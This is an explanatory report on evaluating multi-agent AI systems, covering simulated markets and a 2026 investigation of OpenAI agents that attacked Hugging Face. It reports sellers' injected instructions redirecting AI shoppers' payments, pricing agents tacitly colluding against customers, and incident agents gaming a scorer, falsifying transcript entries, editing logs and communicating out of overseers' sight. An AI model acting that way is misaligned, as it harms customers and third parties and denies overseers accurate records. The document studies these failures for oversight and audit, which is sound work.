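*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, without planting a faulty agent. Teams that checked their work, through a coordinator or through discussion, made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent. Teams whose agents worked separately and never compared results made 4.6% more. Checking had little effect on the share of tasks completed, which was 46.6% for a single agent, 46.3% for teams with a coordinator and 47.7% for teams that used discussion. Both kinds of team needed almost four times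 as many turns as a single agent. Adding a coordinator improved results by 81% on financial analysis, which the agents could divide up, but halved them on a planning task whose steps depended on one another.

The same paper reports that errors grow 17.2-fold in teams without checks and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

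### From set tasks to working teams

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers, and the agents could finish a task in one sitting. Chen's puzzles were simple arithmetic, so an agent that ran a check could be fairly sure of the answer. Checking a flood map is harder, and the checker may be wrong too. D also followed a fixed script, whereas a real agent might fail only on unusual jobs or improve after feedback. Chen ran each scenario only five to ten times per model, and some of those models already have successors, so the results are a poor basis for choosing a model.

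The method is easier to transfer than the results. The owner of an agent team could rerun old jobs with a scripted agent in place of a real one, plant errors, and record how many the team catches and how much time the checks take. This would give estimates of *d* and *c* for the team's own work. The owner would need fairly large samples, because catching 40 of 50 planted errors is consistent with a true catch rate from about 66% to 90%. Chen also suggests using logs to monitor who checks whom. The owner could then see if agents are still checking a teammate long after someone has repaired it.

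When systems have different owners, no organisation can replace another's agent with a script. But each can still use a stand-in for the outside system to send false inputs to its own agents. In the flood response, for example, the planners could send their model a bad map to test whether it detects the error, without help from the analyst who makes the real maps.

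## Simulating a market of agents with different owners

Testing an organisation's agents with a stand-in for an outside system shows how those agents respond to it, but in a market the agents of many owners respond to one another. Researchers can study this by building a whole market and running every agent in it themselves. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes such a market, built mainly at Microsoft, in which customers' agents and businesses' agents search, negotiate and pay with invented money. This market is a laboratory version of what Reid and colleagues call federated governance, where several organisations' agents share an environment under agreed rules.

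### How the simulated market works

Each customer has an assistant agent and each business has a service agent. The assistant searches a catalogue, writes to businesses and pays for one of the offers it receives. The service agent answers questions and makes offers, but it cannot look for customers. At the start, assistants do not know the prices or whether a restaurant has parking, and service agents do not know the customer's budget, so both have to ask.

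The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the smaller one has 33 and 99. All of them are invented, and the businesses are either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. The value of a purchase to the customer is

utility = *V* × *F* − *P*.

*P* is the price. *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. *V* is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. If those items cost $20 on average, *V* is $40, so a customer who pays $18 for a purchase that meets every requirement gains $22. A customer who pays $15 at a restaurant without the required parking loses $15. The study's main measure, **consumer welfare**, is the sum of these gains and losses over all purchases and excludes what businesses earn.

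For comparison, the researchers calculated the results of three simple rules: choose a random business that sells the items, choose the cheapest such business, or choose a random business that has both the items and the amenities. They also calculated the best possible result, in which every customer buys from the cheapest business that has both. No human shoppers took part, so the experiment cannot show whether agents buy better than people do.

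When the assistants had to do their own searching, those built on commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic beat the first two rules. When the market gave each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result.

### Longer lists and worse purchases

The researchers then varied the number of search results from 3 to 100. The table gives approximate welfare totals in dollars, taken from the Microsoft researchers' own web page, *Magentic Marketplace*. The best possible total was about $2,200.

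| Model | 3 results | 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

(The text of the page gives 1,400 for GPT-5 with 100 results, but its chart shows about 1,100, which fits the 44% fall reported in the paper. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in this test.)

Every model did worse with the longer list, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which contacted every business on it. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill up the assistant's context and make a poor offer more likely to arrive early.

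These findings show why the whole market needs its own test. GPT-4o came last of the five models with three results and second with 100, although neither the model nor the customers' needs had changed. A market's operator could not predict the outcome from a score for GPT-4o alone, because the outcome depends on how the market introduces buyers to sellers.

The size of the decline also depends on how the researchers built the market. They created businesses around each customer's order, apparently three per customer, since there were 100 customers and 300 businesses. They also ensured that an offer tailored to one customer would not satisfy another, so most of a list of 100 businesses is irrelevant to any given customer. In a real city, many restaurants could fill the same order, so a longer list might do less harm or even help.

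### The advantage of answering first

Another test looked at the order in which offers arrived. Models that completed purchases took the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever took the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. They warn that businesses in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving their food or lowering their prices.

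There is little evidence for the exact size of this advantage. The published shares are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each may rest on as few as 15 purchases. A related test, on the order of search results, used three identical businesses. If their offers were also equally good, an assistant lost nothing by taking the first. Taking the first offer does harm only when a better one would have come later, which could easily happen with a long list.

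The market's operator might be able to fix this without changing any agent, for instance by holding offers back and delivering them together. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a similar remedy for stock exchanges, where traders also compete on speed. Bansal and colleagues did not test such a fix.

### Dishonest sellers

Businesses in the simulation could also put misleading text in their descriptions. Some claimed false credentials or popularity, some spread alarming claims about competitors, and some included text that posed as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though the most aggressive false instructions had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, false instructions often redirected every payment to the dishonest business. The two smaller models also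 paid businesses more when the businesses lied about their credentials or popularity.

Qwen3-14b paid dishonest sellers very little, but only because it rarely managed to pay anyone. A tester who counted only payments to dishonest sellers would have called it safe.

How much a business gains from dishonesty depends on the other agents in the market. The same text that won no business from customers using Sonnet 4.5 could win all the business of customers using GPT-4o. An honest restaurant could lose those customers even if its own agent worked perfectly.

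### High prices without an agreement

Pricing agents can serve their owners well while harming customers. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two LLM agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit, and could leave notes for itself. The agents could not exchange messages. Their instructions did not mention cooperation or retaliation, or that the competitor was also a program.

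To judge the prices, the researchers calculated two benchmarks. The competitive price, known as the Bertrand–Nash price, is the one at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. The monopoly price gives the highest total profit if one owner controls both firms. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, sets out the calculation for the same market:

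competitive price = *c* + *μ* / (1 − *s*)

monopoly price = *c* + *μ* / (1 − 2*s*).

Here *c* = 1 is the cost of one unit, and *μ* = 0.25 measures how different the two products seem to customers. The variable *s* is each firm's share of all potential customers, including those who buy nothing. Because *s* depends on the price, each equation needs a numerical solution. The monopolist's equation has 2*s* because the monopolist owns both products, and lowering the price of one takes sales from the other. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92.

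At the monopoly price, each firm earns 33.75 per round. If one firm cuts its price to 1.66, it earns about 41 in that round and the other earns about 20. If both keep cutting until they reach the competitive price, each earns only 22.29. High prices can therefore last if each firm expects the other to respond to a cut.

Two GPT-4 agents soon reached prices above the competitive level, and how far above depended on a few words in their instructions. Agents told not to take actions that would "undermine profitability" earned profits close to the monopoly level. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the agents were told that a lower price usually sells more.

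Judging by their notes, one reason is that the agents wanted to avoid price wars. To test this, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the agent set the price again. Across 3,024 trials, prices rose by 0.039 on average. The effect is small, but it shows that the notes influenced the price.

Testing a single agent alone would not have revealed the problem. As the only seller in a market, GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three trial runs. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, its answer was no. The agents never made a secret agreement, so an interaction log would not contain one. Fish and colleagues use "collusion" in a broad sense that includes high prices produced by learning algorithms without human design. Whether such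 pricing is illegal is a separate question.

### Pricing experiments since 2025

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instruction that had produced the highest prices. The average price was 1.79. A common index places a price between the two benchmarks:

index = (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price).

This measure is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. For GPT-5.2 it was about 0.70, although average profit was only 43% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. If both firms had always charged the average price of 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5 per round, but they earned 27.19 on average. Prices must therefore have differed considerably between firms, rounds or runs, and in such cases the average price can make collusion look more successful than it was.

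The first experiments mostly used identical agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-R1, an open model, to test agents that differed from one another. They called an agent patient if it was instructed to maximise profit over a long period.

| Agents in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
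| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One LLM agent, one simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in goals, data or type of program weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's price. The three-agent price, 36% above the competitive level, is not necessarily a sign of stronger collusion, because the monopoly price also rises when there are more products to control. In the market that Fish and colleagues used, the monopoly price would be 46% above the competitive price for three firms, compared with 31% for two.

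Garra repeated the original experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and then tried three remedies. The first warned the agents in their instructions that the market was monitored. The second imposed a penalty that grew with persistent overpricing, which the agents saw only as lower profit. The third added a seller that set random prices around the old competitive level. The table gives the index for the two instructions, using new benchmarks for the market with the additional seller.

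| Remedy | "Protect profit" | "Lower prices sell more" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Penalty | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Additional seller | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The warning helped, but the remedies that changed profits or competition helped more. Each figure is based on only seven runs, and Garra calls the results exploratory. With the second instruction, prices were slightly below the competitive level even without a remedy, whereas GPT-4's had been above it. The wording therefore affected prices in another model too, but the finding that both instructions lead to high prices did not carry over.

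Collusion can also take forms that an experiment with one product per firm would miss. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several goods to produce and divided the market between them.

### How the simulations differ from real markets

The AI agents in these simulations are quite realistic, because a firm could deploy much the same ones. The customers, rules and owners are invented. By contrast, some studies use language models to imitate human subjects, so their results depend on how well a model imitates a person.

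The customers in Magentic Marketplace are unusually strict, since a meal without the requested live music is worth nothing to them. In the pricing experiments, a formula replaces the customers. The market is also static, as Bansal and colleagues acknowledge. Its rules are fixed, it has no reviews or refunds, and nobody learns from one purchase to the next, so a dishonest restaurant never loses its reputation. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and they differed enough from one another that newer ones could produce quite different results.

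The most serious gap is probably that these simulations leave out owners who adapt. A restaurant owner who noticed that fast replies won orders would speed up the agent's replies, and customers who kept getting bad meals would switch to another assistant. In one variation of the pricing experiment, Fish and colleagues gave the two firms' agents different instructions. Both prices stayed above the competitive level, but the firm whose agent was told that lower prices sell more earned the higher profit. The other firm's owner would have good reason to copy that instruction, which might bring both prices down. Owners could also make things worse, for instance by choosing the same pricing agent as their competitors. An experiment with fixed instructions can't show which would happen.

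### Testing a simulation against the field

The best way to validate a simulation is to have it predict the result of a field trial before the trial is run. Researchers could publish their prediction, and a shopping platform could then randomly give some customers' agents 3 search results and others 100. Based on the Magentic figures, customers using Claude Sonnet 4 would lose about 65% of their welfare with the longer list, and those using GPT-4o about 4%. Even if both figures were wrong, the simulation would be useful if it correctly predicted which customers lost more. If it failed to do so, the researchers could replace parts of it with real data, such as actual menus, to find out which invented part caused the error. A correct prediction would still support the simulation only for similar markets.

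Bansal and colleagues, Fish and colleagues, and Garra did not compare their results with a field trial. Keppo and colleagues say that firms started using LLMs for pricing too recently to have produced much public data. They did check that their agents came within 5% of the correct price in simple cases where theory gives the answer. This shows that the agents can do the task, but not that the simulated market resembles real ones.

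Data from older pricing programs offer some indirect support for Keppo and colleagues' finding that mixed types of program weaken collusion. They cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which profit margins rose only when all the local competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. But the petrol stations did not use language models, and the study came before the simulation, so it could not test the simulation's predictions.

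Better data may come from firms that already use such tools. Fish and colleagues mention Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand platform Xianyu. An outside researcher would need to know which model each competitor used and when that model changed, but firms may regard this information as a commercial secret.

### Experiments that nobody could run in a real market

Simulation is useful even before it has been validated, because some of these experiments would be unacceptable in a real market. A researcher cannot spread false food-poisoning claims about real restaurants to see whose agents believe them, or help real competitors keep their prices high. Researchers can also rewind a simulation, change one sentence in an agent's notes and see what price the agent sets, which is impossible in a real market. Simulation can also be cheap. All of Garra's experiments together cost roughly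 $100 in model fees.

A failure in a simulation is also stronger evidence than a success. GPT-4's high prices prove that agents can reach such prices without being told to collude, and a regulator can act on that possibility by asking firms how they test their pricing agents. The reassuring 3% figure for five sellers is much weaker evidence, because the next model, or a market where agents can send messages, might produce a different result. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which agents with other ways to communicate used them to collude.

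The most practical use of simulation for a market's operator is to compare designs before the market opens. The operator could run the same agents with short and long lists, or with offers delivered one at a time and in batches, and drop any design that fails badly. The chosen design would still need a small live trial, since the simulation cannot show how owners will respond to it.

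## Investigating 1,200 agents after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents working on separate tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 began communicating on an improvised message board. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This network was not produced by a simulation or planned by any owner, so a map of the intended links would have left it out.

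*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed public account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI. The three researchers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and were looking for another way to pass.

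The investigation was an audit after the fact. Unlike the organisations in the flood response, OpenAI held most of the records. The investigators had to check whether those records were complete, and there was far more text than they could read.

### Seven questions and six days on site

On 29 July, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
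2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the design of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which is fair because the test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. All three matter for judging whether such an incident could happen again.

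Leaving training out of scope limited what the investigators could learn about the second question. The agents had their original instructions, but on the board they also received requests from other agents, which they may have treated as instructions. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. This might explain a good deal, but the investigators could not pursue it.

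OpenAI first planned a two-day site visit, then invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days between 30 July and 16 August. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems. They received about 1.2 million entries from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each of which recorded one agent's run, including its reasoning text. Most of the board entries were fragments of files, and the analysis identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files among the entries. METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

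### How the evidence changed between visits

During the first visit, the investigators received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection helps reconstruct an attack, but it can easily miss what else the agents were doing. The full contents of the board arrived late on the last day. Wijk and colleagues told OpenAI in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

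On the second visit they measured how much the selection had missed. They took a random sample of messages from the board, found that 15 were about the attack, and looked for the agents that had written them. Three of the 15 authors were in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the search with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them.

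Finding three of 15 is consistent with a true share of 4% to 48%, and finding six of 15 is consistent with 16% to 68%. The larger sample narrows the range to about 20% to 30%. The small sample was enough to show that the transcripts had a serious gap, and it helped persuade OpenAI to supply more.

For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for runs in the incident period that mentioned the board. The investigators used them to discover that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. This became one of the report's three main findings, and it would have been missing if the investigation had ended after four days.

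### Estimating coverage from 100 messages

The investigators then repeated their coverage test on the larger set. They drew 100 random messages posted between 7 and 13 July, excluding file fragments. For each message, an AI agent searched the transcripts for the action that posted it.

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
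| Found neither | 1 |

The report's detailed breakdown of the middle row adds up to seven, so one message may fit two descriptions. Most of the messages in that row came from agents whose transcripts ended too early or lost some activity when the agent's computing environment restarted. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of the messages and the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

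The test works because the board and the transcripts are separate records. If a message on the board has an author who appears in none of the transcripts, a transcript is missing. Nobody could discover this by reading the remaining transcripts alone.

The earlier calculation for test runs that all miss a failure also works for missing authors. If the search had found the author of every one of the 100 sampled messages, up to about 3% of the 63,000 messages, or about 1,900, could still have had authors outside the dataset (with 95% confidence). One author was missing, which raises the upper limit to 4.7%. The best estimate of coverage is 99%, but the sample alone supports only "at least 95.3%", so "well over 95%" is a little too confident. For the actions, 93 out of 100 is consistent with coverage from 86% to 97%. Lowering the 3% limit to 1% would take 299 messages, all with known authors,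 which is not many when a program does the searching.

The sample also measures the share of messages missing from the dataset, which can differ from the share of agents missing. Suppose 50 agents were missing and each had posted ten messages. Their messages would make up 0.8% of the total, and a sample of 100 messages would include none of them 45% of the time. But one of those 50 agents might have suggested an idea that hundreds of others acted on.

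A more basic limit is that all 100 messages came from the main board. The agents also communicated elsewhere, including through files on outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the system that hosted it, but the investigators did not check this figure carefully. Their own search of the transcripts suggested that other channels carried a small minority of the relevant communication. But OpenAI selected most of those transcripts because they mentioned the main board. A group of agents that used only another channel could be missing from both the board and the transcripts, and a larger sample of messages from the board would not reveal it.

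### Reading the logs with AI agents

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Even if each had been only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 65,000 hours to read all 1,300, or more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore left most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model.

The investigators ran 12 searches over the whole set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. The model listed relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, then wrote a summary, and the investigators checked selected passages by hand. One search looked for agents that tried to warn a human. The model found none, though three to six agents briefly considered it.

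The AI agents also matched each message with the agents that wrote and read it, linking separate transcripts into a partial trace of the system. Many messages made little sense without this context. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received work that could be traced to a single coordinating agent, a pattern that one transcript could not have shown.

The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so to put the actions in order, the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 test cases, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours, but the test cases came disproportionately from stretches of transcript with many known times. Errors of hours matter when determining which of two agents influenced the other.

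The reading itself was less reliable. One AI agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When an agent in the incident attached an innocent description to a malicious code change, the AI agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Greenblatt wrote that the outputs were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Both had good reason to want the method to work. Their criticisms fit the poor results of language models in failure attribution, where the logs were far shorter.

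GPT-5.6 Sol also had something like a conflict of interest, because it ran about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no case in which it lied in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

A model from another company could have reread a sample of the transcripts. It would not have been judging copies of itself, though its errors might still have resembled Sol's, given what Kim and colleagues found about models from different companies. The investigators could also have planted known examples in some transcripts and counted how many each search found. Nobody knows how many cases the searches missed, so a result of "none that did it" is weaker evidence than the three to six cases found.

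The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they also say the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. Both claims seem right, so the account of this incident is less certain than an account of a smaller one would be.

### Falsified entries and records outside the agents' reach

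At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that misrepresented an action or its result. Every case the investigators found was a small test and easy to spot. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer they expected to read their transcripts, but OpenAI had not turned on any such check. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed at least one case the investigators knew about from other work.

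Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out that some agents falsified their transcripts without being detected. However, they argue that agents would have had to progress from crude tests to undetectable changes, and that some of the attempts in between should have been visible. This argument is sensible, but it relies on the same searches that missed a known case.

The agents had less success at changing entries already in the record. They edited or deleted logs they could reach, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately, so this did not change what the investigators read. Anyone who runs agents should likewise store logs where no agent can write to them.

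Safe storage protects a log entry only after it is written, so the entry can still be false if the agent controls the environment that reports the result of its action. Detecting this requires a second record, made by the system at the other end of the link. In the aid warehouse, the ordering agent's log might show an order for 50 blankets. The supplier's record would show whether that order arrived and how many blankets it was for.

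Copies also need to be made before agents can alter the originals. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but it says that by 19 July agents had gained administrator control of the system hosting it. The investigators think agents are unlikely to have altered the messages in any important way, but a daily copy kept elsewhere would have left much less doubt.

Hugging Face had records of this second kind. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Staff recovered these actions from logs that the agents had left on an outside machine, then matched them with Hugging Face's own platform logs. The agents fully controlled the outside machine and could have altered its logs, so the platform logs were an important check. The platform logs also deserve some caution, since the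 agents had broken into parts of the platform.

Hugging Face also used AI for the reading, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that agents reconstructed the events in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers. The METR and Redwood investigators had the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI switched off the filters. An investigator without the developer's help would need to have a capable open model ready beforehand.

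The two reconstructions differ on motive. Hugging Face inferred that the attacker wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that understanding the scorer was the stronger motive. Hugging Face's logs were better evidence of what happened to its own systems, but they contained little information about why it happened.

For several days, neither company had all the facts. Hugging Face's first disclosure, on 16 July, did not identify the model behind the attack. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

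An auditor could also test coverage by taking 100 actions from Hugging Face's logs and looking for them in OpenAI's transcripts. This could reveal attackers that never used the main board and so would not appear in a sample of board messages.

### The dispute over scope and redaction

OpenAI chose the period for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week of that period. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The Indian Express objects that OpenAI dictated the terms, so the full story may remain untold. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, covers the whole two months, but in less depth. The investigators did not see that report beforehand and had no mandate to check it.

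The terms let the investigators describe the scope and conditions of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100. It also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. They were allowed to tell readers if a redaction had removed something important that they could not describe, and they state that this did not happen.

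Wijk and colleagues consider the investigation an "excellent precedent". OpenAI let them investigate while its own inquiry was still under way, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and invited them back when they said their data was incomplete. They also acknowledge feeling pressure, because METR depends on good relations with AI companies and they knew a report could discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They say this affected some judgement calls in drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

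Others judged the terms by what an investigator would ideally have. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. METR itself had proposed that outside experts be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The investigators could do neither with the main model in the attack, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed even to its own researchers.

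The criticism is fair, but it applies more to the system than to this report. The access was good enough to answer most of the seven questions, and the coverage estimate lets readers judge the answers. But no rule required OpenAI to allow the second and third visits. If it had stopped after the first two days, the public would have had a report based on about a quarter of the relevant activity. A less cooperative company could cite this precedent and offer only the first visit.

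### Later inquiries and evaluators inside the companies

METR and Redwood had another project at OpenAI that overlapped with this one. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each examined how OpenAI monitors its agents, with access to internal code, documents and some staff. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

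In the autumn, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, began investigating AI companies, and METR began examining separate incidents at Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a loss of control. A court or regulator may be able to demand records that OpenAI kept out of scope, but neither the FTC's investigation nor California's lawsuit has yet produced a public account of the agents' behaviour.

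In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period. Negotiations soon turned to who would control publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

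The agreements that followed differ considerably. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the terms at Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo set out its conditions in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and thezvi quotes its rules on publication in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

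| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | Three people, six days; data on request | OpenAI could redact; investigators could say if something important was missing |
| Review of OpenAI's monitoring | Two people, three weeks; code, documents, some staff | Broad summary only; evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months; selected models and data | OpenAI may request redactions; Apollo can explain their effect |
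| METR at Anthropic | Six people; roughly the access of internal risk staff | Anthropic cannot block publication and may request removals only in narrow categories |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak with other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

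In the Hugging Face case, conversations with staff supplied evidence that the datasets lacked. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. The transcripts could not have shown this because virtually all of them dated from July. Under its rules, Apollo could publish such a statement only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so.

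Employees must also be willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious.

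Better access alone will not solve the problem of reading what 1,200 agents wrote to one another. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says that each step from a model to a system to several agents adds sources of variation to the result. As ITPro describes them, none of the four assessments at OpenAI focuses mainly on communication between agents. METR's comes closest, because it covers monitoring and focuses on OpenAI's largest training run that rewards models for succeeding at tasks. The improvised boards appeared in training two months before the attack, so that run is a sensible place to look for the next board.

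## Securities markets: one audit trail for many automated traders

OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the record of the July attack, and no rule required them to combine the two parts. US stock markets have had such a rule since 2012, which requires brokers and exchanges to report their orders to one database. Exchanges can also stop all trading when prices fall too far, without first finding out who is responsible. Rival firms' trading programs affect one another in these markets all day, mostly through prices. Most of these programs are much simpler than LLM agents, but they trade in a real market, where their owners adapt in ways that simulated markets leave out.

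### Half an hour on 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because of Europe's debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began an automated sale of 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), describes how the sale led to a crash in both markets.

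The company's program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often but rarely hold much for long. They soon began reselling, which raised the volume, so the company's program sold faster. For example, if high-frequency traders had doubled one minute's volume from 20,000 to 40,000 contracts by trading with each other, the program's target for the next minute would have doubled from 1,800 to 3,600, although nobody new wanted to buy.

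The E-Mini fell about 3% in four minutes. High-frequency traders then passed contracts back and forth, trading more than 27,000 in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Offers to buy shrank to less than 1% of their morning level. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise.

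Other firms had meanwhile bought cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Many trading programs there paused automatically when prices moved sharply, so that staff could check for faulty data or excessive risk. Each pause was sensible, but so many firms paused or withdrew that some shares had almost no buyers. Orders with no price limit were then filled at "stub quotes", token prices that firms posted only because they had to quote something. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. That evening, the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, FINRA, agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

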